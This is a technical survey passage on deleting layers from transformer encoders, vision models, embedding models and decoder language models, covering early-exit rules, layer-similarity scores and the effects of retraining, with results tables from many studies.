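The 2021 experiments measured task scores on validation data, but a layer could matter in ways those scores don't capture, such as by affecting the model's confidence. In the earlier example, removing four layers cut a review's margin from 8 to 3 without changing its label. With two labels, this lowers the label's probability from 99.97% to 95.3%. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, is about 145 times higher for the shortened model on this review. A company that sends every review below 99% to a human reader would now send this one. Phang and colleagues did not test whether the probabilities of their shortened models were still reliable.

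They also drew each validation set from the same dataset as the training examples. The experiment therefore does not rule out the possibility that a model fine-tuned on Yelp reviews needs its last layers for hospital complaints or sarcastic film reviews, even if it rarely needs them for other Yelp reviews.

Finally, each of the twelve tasks requires one label, score or choice per input. None requires labeling every token, as in finding the names of people and places, or extracting the exact words that answer a question. Removing layers may leave the CLS vector usable but the vectors for individual tokens unfit for such tasks. Merchant and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a difference, since fine-tuning for dependency parsing, which requires an answer for every word, changed much more of BERT than fine-tuning for MNLI did. Studies of vision models from 2026 partly address this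 question.

### Image classifiers

Viespoli and Nanni (October 2026) removed layers from image classifiers and, without retraining them or changing their heads, tested them on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ranked the layers by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output on 512 images, then removed those with the highest similarity. This is a form of skipping, since the removed layers need not be late ones.

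| Model | Layers | Full accuracy | Effect of removing whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5% | 8 removed: relative loss under 1%; 10 removed: relative loss of 1.6% |
| SwinV2-Base | 24 | 84.7% | Accuracy declines after a few removals |
| DeiT-Base | 12 | 81.8% | Tolerates about twice as many removals as ViT-Base |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3% | 1 removed: loses 7 points; 4 removed: 3.3% accuracy |

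Removing eight layers from DINOv2 lets it process 24% more images per second. Its size is one obvious reason it tolerates the removal, but size can't explain why ViT and DeiT differ in tolerance, since they have the same architecture. ViT was trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet, whereas DeiT was trained on ImageNet alone, with heavy image distortion and other regularisation. ELECTRA and BERT also share a design but differ after training in how well they tolerate missing layers.

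DINOv2 also differs from a fine-tuned RoBERTa in that its encoder learned from unlabelled images, and only a linear head on top of it was trained on ImageNet labels. Fine-tuning can't have made the information needed for classification available in the middle layers, so DINOv2's redundancy must come from pretraining.

Viespoli and Nanni then fitted new linear heads to the shortened models on twelve other datasets, including ones of tree bark and plankton. ViT with four layers removed averaged 77.3%, compared with 79.3% for the full model. With its original head, the same shortened model had scored only 3.3% on ImageNet. The datasets are different, and most have far fewer classes, but such a large gap suggests that much of the information had survived in a form the original head could not use. Testing only with the original head would have made nearly all of ViT's layers seem indispensable.

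Refitting did not restore performance in every model. Pruned versions of DINOv3, a newer 24-layer encoder, were significantly worse than the full model in every configuration that Viespoli and Nanni tested for significance. Removing four whole layers lowered its average from 84.9% to 77.2%. DINOv3 was trained to imitate a model with about 7 billion parameters. Viespoli and Nanni conjecture that compressing such a large model into a small one leaves little spare capacity, but they had evidence from only one such model.

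Removing the same number of components at random tested whether the similarity ranking mattered. On ViT and SwinV2, random removal lowered scores by 7 to 13 points, compared with at most 5 for removal by similarity. On DINOv2, the two methods did not differ significantly. Its redundancy seems to be spread through the whole stack, so there may be no particular set of redundant layers.

Two of the twelve datasets test the models on shifted data, with satellite images from regions absent from the training set and plankton photographed with a different instrument. Shortened versions of DINOv2 and SwinV2 beat the full models on these in most configurations. This is encouraging, but the heads had only five passes through the training data, and some of the full models' heads were plainly undertrained. On one small medical dataset, the full DINOv2 model assigned every image to the same class and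 scored 41.7%. Removing eight MLP sublayers raised the score to 85%, which is stronger evidence about the head's training than about the MLPs.

Accuracy can also hide damage to rare classes. On the six datasets with classes of unequal size, Viespoli and Nanni compared accuracy with macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. The average gap was 9.2 points for full models and 12.3 points for models with eight layers removed.

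### 3D reconstruction

The 3D-reconstruction models that Zhang and colleagues studied (September 2026) output a dense map of 3D points as well as camera positions, so they need good vectors for every image patch. Deleting runs of consecutive layers did little harm in two regions, a broad one near the input and a narrower one near the output. Deleting runs that included layers between these regions did more harm.

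The difference from RoBERTa, in which the first layer mattered most and the late layers least, is smaller than this apparent reversal suggests. Zhang and colleagues left intact a separate pretrained image encoder that processes each photograph first. The "early" layers in their experiment therefore receive vectors that already contain a good deal of context, while RoBERTa's layer 1 receives bare embeddings.

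The range of late layers that could be removed was slightly wider for errors in the camera's path than for errors in the 3D points, which are per-patch outputs. This is expected if a single summary answer needs less late processing than a detailed one. Deleting an early run and a late run of layers together caused roughly the sum of the harm from deleting each alone, so the late layers were evidently no more necessary when the early ones were missing.

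Zhang and colleagues used two datasets to choose which layers to delete, and the same choices also worked well on two others. Their most striking results, such as a model that keeps nearly all its accuracy with 30 of 48 layers, came after they fitted a linear map to replace each run of deleted layers. Fitting these maps is light retraining, so those results don't show that deletion alone is harmless.

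### Embedding models

The Yelp classifier's output depends on one direction in its CLS vector. An embedding model has a harder task because it must give similar texts similar vectors, and users compare those vectors directly, normally by cosine similarity. No classification head filters out the irrelevant directions, so any late update that changes the angles between these vectors changes the result.

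Removing late layers from encoders fine-tuned only on their last layer's vectors makes their embeddings much worse. In *2D Matryoshka Sentence Embeddings*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT-base to embed sentences, then took the vectors from layer 6 instead of layer 12. The average correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, fell by 33.4 points. It fell by 7.2 points when they also applied the training loss to randomly chosen earlier layers. The middle layers could therefore produce good embeddings, but ordinary fine-tuning had not trained them to. Rep and colleagues also got unsatisfactory results when they fine-tuned on the last layer's vectors and then used an earlier layer's.

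In *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training*, González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025) showed more precisely which layers fine-tuning changes. They fine-tuned MPNet, an encoder the same size as BERT-base, to give two excerpts from the same scientific abstract similar vectors. They then measured at every layer how often an abstract's nearest neighbours shared its subject. Fine-tuning hardly altered the early layers, and this proportion rose steeply towards layer 12. Training only the last two layers worked almost as well as training all twelve. On some kinds of task, layer 11 was slightly better than layer 12, so the last layer was sometimes dispensable. Removing the last four layers, however, would have lost most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

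Decoder language models without any embedding training behave differently. *ReverseEOL* (2026) took text embeddings from three models of about 7 billion parameters and found that the last layer was consistently worse than the best earlier one, while the second-last was the best or close to it. The usual explanation is that the last layer prepares the vector for predicting the next token rather than for summarising the text. *FreeRet* (2025) makes a similar case for models that process both images and text, and removes the final MLP sublayer. Removing more layers brought no further benefit and made the 7-billion-parameter version worse.

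E5-Mistral is a decoder language model fine-tuned to retrieve documents. Lei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, removed parts of it without retraining and measured the quality of its search rankings on 13 datasets. The full model averaged 59.1 out of 100.

| Parts removed | 8 removed | 16 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayers | 54.3 | 2.7 |
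| MLP sublayers | 57.2 | 24.7 |
| Whole layers | 23.8 | 12.9 |

Removing half of the retriever's 32 attention sublayers made it useless, even though the removed sublayers were the ones whose outputs most resembled their inputs. Lei and colleagues had measured this similarity on 256 samples of general web text, and a high score there evidently did not guarantee that a sublayer was unnecessary for search. They attribute the collapse to attention's role in a retriever, which is to gather the meaning of a whole document into one vector.

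That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing 16 whole layers also removes 16 attention sublayers, and the model then scored higher, at 12.9. Similarly, DINOv2 kept 98.4% of its accuracy without ten whole layers but only 83.7% without ten attention sublayers. The two procedures may have removed attention from different depths. An MLP left in the model may also do harm when the attention sublayer before it is missing, because it then transforms vectors unlike those it received in training.

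## Removing layers and then training: shortened encoders and early exits

Engineers who shorten an encoder usually train it again afterwards to get a small model that works. A good score then shows that the shorter model can learn the task, but not that the removed layers contributed nothing. A poor score is more informative, because it shows that the remaining layers did not learn to replace the removed ones even after training on the available data.

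### Five ways to shorten a pretrained encoder

Sajjad and colleagues removed layers from the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet before any fine-tuning, then fine-tuned what remained for three passes through the training data. Their seven GLUE tasks included MRPC (do two sentences mean the same thing?) and QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer to a question?). They left out CoLA because its scores varied too much from run to run. They chose the layers to remove in five ways:

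- **Top:** the last two, four or six layers.
- **Alternate:** every other layer, counting back from the end, such as 9 and 11.
- **Symmetric:** layers in the middle, such as 6 and 7.
- **Bottom:** the first layers.
- **Contribution-based:** the layers that change the CLS vector least, by the cosine similarity of their input and output.

Removing the first layers was the worst choice in every model. Removing the last layers was the best way to drop four or six, but the loss in score varied widely between tasks. The table gives the change in score, in points.

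| Model | Last layers removed | Average over seven tasks | Best task | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | −1.33 | STS-B, −0.09 | RTE, −5.05 |
| BERT | 4 | −2.00 | RTE, 0.00 | MRPC, −8.58 |
| BERT | 6 | −2.91 | STS-B, −0.34 | MRPC, −7.84 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | +0.84 | RTE, +2.89 | QNLI, −0.50 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | +0.06 | RTE, +1.45 | QNLI, −1.16 |
| RoBERTa | 6 | −1.64 | QQP, +0.43 | RTE, −4.33 |
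| XLNet | 2 | −0.54 | RTE, +0.36 | MRPC, −1.96 |
| XLNet | 4 | −0.23 | RTE, +2.17 | MRPC, −1.23 |
| XLNet | 6 | −1.81 | QQP, +0.07 | MRPC, −5.64 |

RoBERTa did better without its last two layers on six of the seven tasks. With six layers removed, its advantage over XLNet is smaller than Sajjad and colleagues' summary suggests. They report an average loss of 0.89 points for RoBERTa, which is close to its average when RTE and MRPC are excluded, but their averages for BERT and XLNet include both tasks.

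RTE and MRPC have only 277 and 408 validation examples. BERT's loss of 5.05 points on RTE is a net loss of 14 correct answers, which Sajjad and colleagues found statistically insignificant using McNemar's test. On MRPC, the 8.58-point loss is a net loss of 35 correct answers. The full model made 49 errors and the shortened one 84, so at most 133 answers can have changed between right and wrong. Even if all of them did, a net loss of 35 is well past the test's usual threshold for significance. However, the test compares two particular models, and another fine-tuning run might give a smaller gap.

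Some tasks need few layers. XLNet stayed within a point of its full score on QQP with only its first three layers. On QNLI, by contrast, BERT could lose only one layer before its score fell by more than a point. The tasks may differ because duplicate questions often share words, while a question and its answer may not.

BERT cut to six layers scored 81.1 on MNLI, compared with 84.0 for the full model and 81.8 for DistilBERT, a six-layer encoder trained separately to imitate BERT. Removing half the layers also cut the parameters by 40% and halved the running time.

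Sajjad and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the full model before removing its last six layers and fine-tuning again. On MNLI, BERT then scored 80.9, slightly worse than when the layers were removed straight after pretraining, and XLNet scored 83.8, slightly better than its 83.5 without the extra round. The extra round made little difference, so one round of fine-tuning was enough for six layers to learn what they could of the task. In a separate comparison, removing BERT's layers 11 and 12 lowered the average score by 1.33 points, while removing 6 and 7 lowered it by 0.97 and removing 9 and 11 lowered it even less. If the last two layers did nothing useful, removing them should have caused the smallest drop.

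### Similar layers that BERT still needed

The contribution-based method removes layers that barely change the CLS vector, on the assumption that they are dispensable. With a similarity threshold of 0.95, it selected layers 3 and 5 of BERT. Lowering the threshold to 0.925 added layers 8 and 9. Removing these layers worked poorly even with fine-tuning afterward, so a layer's small effect on the CLS vector did not mean that BERT could do without it.

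The same method worked well on XLNet, where it selected layers 9 to 11 for removal, or 8 to 11 with a lower threshold. This is weak evidence that similarity is a useful guide, because removing late layers from XLNet worked well anyway. The results from the two models suggest that position mattered more than similarity, which is also Sajjad and colleagues' interpretation.

The failure in BERT may occur because the score covers only the CLS vector. If BERT works like the vision transformer that Raghu and colleagues studied, layers 3 and 5 barely change that vector but substantially change the vectors of the other tokens.

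### The best place to cut

*Compressing BERT for Binary Text Classification via Adaptive Truncation before Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested every depth by cutting BERT after each layer and fine-tuning all twelve versions. On CoLA, the models with nine and ten layers beat the full one. On RTE, the eight-layer model did best. On Chinese hotel reviews, the full model did best, but every version with at least two layers was competitive.

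The highest of twelve test scores will often beat the full model's by luck. The study's main method avoids this by choosing the depth before fine-tuning, based on how well the pretrained vectors at each layer separate the two classes. Models cut this way beat full BERT on five of eight datasets. Late layers can therefore be a worse starting point for some tasks, apart from what they do after fine-tuning.

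ELECTRA's sentence embeddings are the extreme case. When Rep and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to rate sentence similarity, its last three layers made the embeddings worse. The damage was far greater in the large model, where the full 24-layer version reached a correlation with human ratings of 35.5 (out of 100) and the version cut after layer 12 reached 80.5. The drop in the last layers also appeared in German, Spanish and Korean.

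Choosing where to cut is difficult. The base model did best on the validation data when cut after layer 3, and that version scored 75.3 on the test data. This was 8.4 points above the full model but about three points below the version cut after layer 9. Even the layer 9 version scored below BERT, so removing ELECTRA's last layers fixed only part of the problem.

In *Bekko Embedding*, Tateno (July 2026) found that the most useful late layer is not always the last. Tateno shortened mmBERT-small, a multilingual encoder with 22 layers numbered 0 to 21, and fine-tuned each version to search English documents. The full model scored 0.515 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1.

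| Layers kept | 13 layers | 7 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers plus layer 18 | 0.496 | 0.469 | 0.453 |
| First layers plus layer 21, the last | 0.480 | 0.463 | 0.456 |
| First layers only | 0.455 | 0.429 | 0.333 |

Plain truncation did worse than both alternatives at every size, although it was the best method for large cuts in Sajjad and colleagues' classifiers. Keeping layer 18 worked better than keeping layer 21 in the 13- and 7-layer models. Keeping layer 21 worked better in the four-layer model, but Tateno regards that difference as noise. Tateno suggests that the last layer may be too specialised in predicting masked words.

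Every third layer of mmBERT attends to the whole text, and the others attend to a window of 128 tokens. Layers 18 and 21 are whole-text layers, but that doesn't explain their value, because the truncated models have as many whole-text layers as the other models in their column. At four layers, for example, the whole-text layers are 0 and 3 in the truncated model, and 0 and either 18 or 21 in the better versions. The advantage must therefore come from the late layer's pretrained weights.

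The early layers mattered as well. Keeping only layers 18 to 21 gave 0.413, well below the mixed models but better than keeping only layers 0 to 3. With 13 layers, however, keeping the first 13 worked better than keeping the last 13.

The gap between sizes was smaller after more training. In the quick test, the 4-layer model that kept layer 18 was 9% behind its 13-layer counterpart. Tateno then trained both on about 1.1 billion text pairs and a smaller set of difficult examples, and the gap was 4% on a 14-language version of the same kind of test. The change of test may explain part of the narrowing, but the result fits the general problem with retraining, which is that the final score depends less on which layers were removed as the amount of retraining grows.

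### Early exit, step by step

In 2020, two research groups published rules for deciding when an early-exit model should stop, and later work has built on both.

In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) added a small classifier after each layer of BERT and RoBERTa. They fine-tuned the model in the usual way, froze it, and trained the added classifiers on its intermediate vectors. After each layer, the program calculates the entropy of the classifier's label probabilities, −Σ p ln p. For two labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has all the probability, to 0.69, when both are equally likely. If the entropy is below a chosen threshold, the program returns the most likely label and stops. Otherwise it runs the next layer.

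Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, used agreement between layers instead. Their method, PABEE, counts how many times in a row a layer's classifier gives the same label as the one before, and resets the count to 0 when the label changes. The model stops once the count reaches a chosen number, called the patience. For tasks with a numerical answer, two predictions agree if they are close enough.

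The table shows both rules applied to the review "The soup was cold but the staff were lovely", with invented probabilities. The entropy threshold is 0.3, the patience is 3 and the correct label is "positive".

| After layer | Probability of "positive" | Entropy | Label | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.69 | negative | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.61 | negative | 1 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.28 | negative | 2 |
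| 4 | 0.55 | 0.69 | positive | 0 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.66 | positive | 1 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.60 | positive | 2 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.50 | positive | 3 |

The entropy rule stops after layer 3 with the wrong answer, perhaps because the classifier responded to the word "cold". The patience rule continues to layer 7 and returns the right one. But if layer 4 had also predicted "negative", the counter would have reached 3 there, and the patience rule would have returned the same wrong answer one layer later. A stricter entropy threshold would also have avoided the mistake, but it would have required running more layers.

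*Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection* (2025) distinguishes premature exit, where the model stops on a wrong answer, from delayed exit, where it continues past a right one. The entropy rule makes the first error here, and the patience rule makes the second after layers 4, 5 and 6. Premature exit is a real risk in shallow layers. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) found that after layer 4 of BERT-large, about 12% of QNLI examples had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong label. Later rules are designed to reduce both errors. Among those that *DE³-BERT* (2024) reviews, one combines confidence with patience and another trains a separate component to predict whether an early answer is correct.

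The two 2020 methods also provide different evidence about redundancy. DeeBERT's classifiers read from a frozen encoder, so they show what the intermediate layers contain after ordinary fine-tuning, much like Phang and colleagues' refitted heads. Zhou and colleagues trained the encoder and all its classifiers together, weighting the loss at layer j by j. Joint training encourages the early layers to produce usable answers, so their method's success is weaker evidence about an ordinary fine-tuned model.

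### What the exits saved

DeeBERT cut BERT's running time on SST-2 by 40% with a loss of 0.6 points, and RoBERTa's by 33% with no loss. On MNLI, RoBERTa lost 0.1 points when Xin and colleagues cut its running time by 23%, but 3.9 points when they cut it by 29%. Its accuracy stayed low through the first few layers, rose quickly and then levelled off, so exiting slightly too early reduced accuracy substantially. On SST-2, RoBERTa's last four layers seemed redundant to Xin and colleagues. Phang and colleagues later removed the same number of layers from their Yelp classifier.

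PABEE made ALBERT 1.57 times as fast and raised its average score on eight GLUE tasks from 84.4 to 85.1 on the validation data and from 80.4 to 80.9 on the test data. Zhou and colleagues used a patience of 6, so no input could stop before layer 7, and the greatest possible speed-up was about 1.7. The measured speed-up was close to that limit, so most inputs must have stopped at or near layer 7.

BERT became 1.62 times as fast but lost 0.9 points on MNLI and 0.1 on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its intermediate layers perform worse because pretraining never connected them to an output head. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, including the last, which may be why it adapts better.

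The reason for ALBERT's gain is less clear. Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that agreement between classifiers can raise accuracy on two-label tasks. With 12 classifiers, and error rates of 20% at the intermediate ones and 10% at the last, a patience of 4 is enough to do so. But the proof assumes that the classifiers make mistakes independently. They all read from the same residual stream, and in DeeBERT, Xin and colleagues found that different layers' predictions were highly correlated and that combining them brought no significant improvement. Training with the extra classifiers may itself have improved ALBERT. However, its accuracy peaked at a patience of 6 or 7 and fell when more inputs ran through all the layers, so the early exits seem to have contributed too.

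Zhou and colleagues also compared PABEE with plain truncation, but their baseline was weak. Their 9-layer BERT lost 3.1 points on MNLI, while Sajjad and colleagues' 8-layer version lost only 1.5. PABEE lost 0.9, a modest improvement over the 8-layer version, which should run about 1.5 times as fast as the full model. Both 2020 studies also measured speed on one input at a time, whereas in a batch, easy inputs may have to wait for hard ones.

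Better exits can make more accurate predictions from the same layers. Li and Zhu (2026), in *ACL*, gave each exit its own small attention layer and trained the intermediate exits to match the last one's representations. RoBERTa's exit at layer 6 then outperformed DistilBERT and TinyBERT, which had both needed extra pretraining. The attention layer helped because it lets an exit collect information from tokens other than CLS. Some of the knowledge that seems to be missing at layer 6 is therefore present in the other tokens, but an exit with attention also performs some of the computation of a removed layer.

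### Right answers that later layers spoil

An early exit can be more accurate than the full model if later layers sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used the term "overthinking" for when a network continues after an intermediate classifier is already correct. Usually this only wastes computation, but they called it destructive when the final answer is wrong.

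The experiments used convolutional image networks, not transformers. One network classified 59% of images correctly among 200 classes. For another 16%, more than a third of its errors, the final classifier was wrong but at least one of six intermediate classifiers was right. However, six extra classifiers provide six extra chances to be right, so an early correct answer doesn't prove that the network had a stable answer and lost it. The same count would be almost meaningless for positive-or-negative sentiment labels, because six independent random guesses would include at least one correct label 98% of the time.

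A network with a planted backdoor gives clearer evidence that late layers can do harm. The network had learned to label any image with a small white square as a dog. Its fourth intermediate classifier was right on 87% of the marked images, but its last classifier was right on only 12%, so the late layers made most of the change from the right label to the wrong one. When Kaya and colleagues let inputs exit early once a classifier was confident, accuracy on these images rose to 84%.

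Zhou and colleagues showed that ALBERT's error rate on MRPC rose after layer 10 while the entropy of its predictions kept falling, so the last two layers made it more confident but less accurate. MRPC's validation set is too small for this result to be strong evidence on its own, but Xin and colleagues also saw slight drops in performance over the last layers of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on some tasks.

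### Early exit and retraining in 2026

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found less layer redundancy in newer decoders than in older ones, which weakens the case for early exit in newer models. For encoders, Khan and Tiwari's *Sirius-Tiamat* (November 2026) compares early exit, fixed cuts and retraining on one model, Laya. This 28-layer encoder reads a text, a question and several options and gives each option a probability. Khan and Tiwari measured accuracy and also counted how many of the full model's decisions changed.

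On data like Laya's training data, a fixed cut had to keep 22 layers to change no more than 1% of decisions. Early exit based on the raw probabilities was worse, using 22.8 layers on average, but recalibrating the probabilities reduced this to 20.4. Without recalibration, confidence at an intermediate depth is a poor stopping signal. For instance, removing the last six layers without retraining changed fewer than 1% of decisions but raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.9% to 39.2%.

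Retraining allowed much deeper cuts, but mainly on the family of tasks used in training. On those tasks, removing 12 layers without further training changed 44% of Laya's decisions. This fell to 9% after Khan and Tiwari trained the remaining 16-layer model to imitate the full one. On public exam and common-sense questions unlike the training data, the share of changed decisions fell only from 62% to 45%.

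Neither figure measures lost ability very well. Laya is close to chance on the public questions, so many of the changes there replace one guess with another. Some of the familiar tasks may need little depth. A word-frequency classifier with no transformer layers scored 89.9% on six tasks, four of them familiar to Laya and two not, while Laya scored 84.2%.

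## Deleting layers from decoder language models

Researchers have deleted a quarter to a half of the layers in some decoder language models with little effect on how well they answer exam-style questions. This is more surprising than it would be for a sentiment classifier, because a decoder has not been fine-tuned for a single task and must rank its whole vocabulary for every token it writes. The layers that can be deleted are usually in the second half of the stack, except for the last layer.

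### Deleting and swapping single layers

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, one at a time, without retraining. They measured the model's perplexity on text from the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

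Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Layer 1 was also the main exception in RoBERTa, but perplexity is a stricter test than the task scores used to evaluate that model. It rises whenever the model assigns a lower probability to the correct token, even if its top prediction stays the same.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, and swapped neighbouring layers. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of these layers matters less than their presence.

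Changing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, which spread over many tokens rather than concentrating on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding that converts each token's vector into the form the other layers use. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

Keeping 95% of predictions is less impressive for a model that writes long answers. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 20-token answer would stay the same only 36% of the time. If the chance were 28% per token, the answer would stay the same about one time in 700.

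### Two scores for choosing layers

There are 28 million ways to delete nine layers from a 32-layer model, so researchers usually choose layers by a score calculated from the intact model. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

BIₗ = 1 − mean of cos(xₗ, xₗ₊₁)

Men and colleagues score each layer by its Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, averaged over all tokens in a set of sample texts. They delete the layers with the lowest scores. Sajjad and colleagues had used the same cosine similarity to choose layers in BERT, but only for the CLS token.

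Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, scored a whole run of n layers at once. They used the angular distance between the vector that enters the run and the vector that leaves it:

d(xₗ, xₗ₊ₙ) = (1/π) arccos(cos(xₗ, xₗ₊ₙ))

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Gromov and colleagues measured it at the last token of each text, because that is the only token that can attend to all the others. For each n, they deleted the run with the smallest average distance.

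For a single layer, the two scores carry the same information. A cosine of 0.95 gives a Block Influence of 0.05 and an angular distance of 0.10. They can disagree about a run of layers. Suppose each of ten layers has a cosine of 0.95, which means that it turns the vector by about 18 degrees:

| How the ten turns combine | Block Influence of each layer | Angular distance across the run |
|---|---|---|
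| All in the same direction | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Each at right angles to all earlier vectors | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Later turns cancel earlier ones | 0.05 | 0 |

Gromov and colleagues expected a run of layers to be safe to delete if the distance between its input and output was small, because the next layer would then receive nearly the same input as before. They also expected deletions near the end to do less harm, because fewer later layers would be affected. But neither score measures whether a change in the vector affects the model's answer.

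### Deleting a quarter of the layers

Men and colleagues calculated Block Influence on a collection of books, then deleted nine or ten layers from each of four models without retraining. They tested the models on 13 datasets, including MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects on which random guessing would score about 25%. The layer numbers below start at 0.

| Model | Layers in full model | Layers deleted | MMLU before and after | Average before and after |
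|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 21–29 | 45.4 → 44.0 | 47.8 → 41.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 26–35 | 55.0 → 54.7 | 55.1 → 50.5 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 32 | 22–30 | 53.9 → 45.8 | 57.7 → 49.1 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 40 | 26–35 | 59.5 → 52.1 | 62.3 → 54.4 |

Although Men and colleagues scored each layer separately, the layers they deleted formed one unbroken run in every model, always stopping short of the last layer. Llama-2-13B lost a quarter of its layers and only 0.3 points on MMLU. (The introduction to *ShortGPT* gives its shortened score as 52.2, but the detailed results give 54.69.)

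Men and colleagues say their method keeps about 90% of performance, which is generous. The full Llama-2-7B scored 33.0 on a test with three possible labels and 50.0 on one with two options. Guessing would score about the same, so removing layers was unlikely to lower these scores much. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, removing layers lowered the model's score from 71.3 to 53.0.

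The choice of measure matters even more in another of their experiments, on a version of Llama-2-7B with lower-precision weights. Deleting nine layers barely changed its MMLU score, from 43.2 to 43.4, but raised its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, which means that the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell to about a fifth. The nine layers are therefore redundant for answering MMLU questions but not for predicting text.

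Men and colleagues replaced the layers deleted from Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and trained the model on 50 billion tokens. Its average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, which recovered less than a third of the drop caused by the deletion.

### A sudden collapse in question answering

Gromov and colleagues deleted more and more layers from seven models with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat and then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The point of collapse differed between model families:

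| Model family | Share of layers deleted at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen | about 20% |

For Llama-2-70B, the fall came between 40% and 50% deletion, or 32 to 40 of its 80 layers. The larger Llama-2 models tolerated more deletion than the smaller ones. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models may have had more training relative to their size, leaving fewer spare parameters, or that deep models can simply tolerate losing more layers.

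They ran each experiment with and without brief retraining, which they call healing. To heal a model, they stored its weights at 4-bit precision and trained small matrices added to the MLPs on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. For Llama 2, even the larger amount is under 0.02% of the two trillion tokens used in pretraining.

Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly and delayed the collapse slightly, so most of the models' tolerance for losing layers did not depend on it. The scores after healing may also be slightly too high, because when the standard setting harmed a model, Gromov and colleagues chose the size of the added matrices by MMLU accuracy, one of the measures they then reported.

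Healing had a much larger effect on next-token prediction. Without it, the loss rose sharply to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. After healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past that point. A shortened Llama-2-70B could therefore predict web text fairly well while scoring no better than chance on MMLU.

Gromov and colleagues left the reason for this difference open. Part of the reason may be that deletions can shrink the margin behind a correct answer without changing the answer, as with the Yelp classifier. This would explain why early damage does not always lower accuracy, but not why so many answers change within such a narrow range.

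### The last layer

In most of the models Gromov and colleagues tested, neighbouring layers became more similar with depth. But groups of consecutive layers that included the last one had some of the largest angular distances between input and output, so Gromov and colleagues concluded that the last layer should always be kept. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) also found that the last layer's output resembled its input less than any other layer's did in Llama-2-7B and 13B.

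Men and colleagues traced the last layer's importance mainly to its MLP. On book text, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.60. Deleting the last layer raised this to 13.37, and deleting only that layer's MLP raised it to 12.35. Deleting only its attention sublayer barely raised it, to 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output head, which is plausible because only the head uses that MLP's output.

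Deleting the layers just before the last one can badly reduce accuracy, even if the last layer is kept. When Gromov and colleagues did this to Llama-2-70B without healing, accuracy quickly fell to near chance. With healing, the model did about as well as one whose deleted layers were chosen by angular distance. They took this as evidence that healing repairs the join between the remaining layers and does not teach the model new knowledge.

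Tyukin and colleagues deleted about a third of Llama-2-13B's layers without retraining and found that keeping the last layer made the model worse. When they cut all the layers from the end, including the last one, its MMLU score fell only from 55.4 to 51.8. When they deleted the same share of layers but kept the last one, the score fell to 19.1, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that the last layer's MLP could not properly process the altered input. In the 7B model, however, keeping the last layer made almost no difference to MMLU.

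These results need some caution. For models that keep the last layer, Tyukin and colleagues report the same scores for deleting whole layers as for deleting only MLPs on three of their four tests. The MMLU scores differ, but at least one set of the matching scores is probably a copying error.

Together, the results on the last layer show why a layer can change the vector a lot without having a large effect on every test. The last layer can greatly improve the probabilities over the whole vocabulary without much changing the ranking of the four answer letters in an MMLU question.

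### Why encoders can be cut to the end

Tyukin and colleagues' truncated Llama-2-13B is the closest decoder equivalent of the shortened Yelp classifier. Both models had about a third of their layers removed, including the last, with no further training. The classifier's score fell by 0.6 points, while the decoder's fell by 3.6 points on MMLU but 35.3 on HellaSwag, from 82.1 to 46.8.

The difference between the two decoder scores probably comes from what the model has to produce. Answering an MMLU question requires comparing four letters. The usual HellaSwag method compares the probabilities of four whole endings, so an error in any token's probability can affect the result. A fine-tuned encoder's head has a simpler task than either, since it only has to put a review on the correct side of one boundary. That is why removing layers all the way to the end of the encoder causes so little loss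 in performance.

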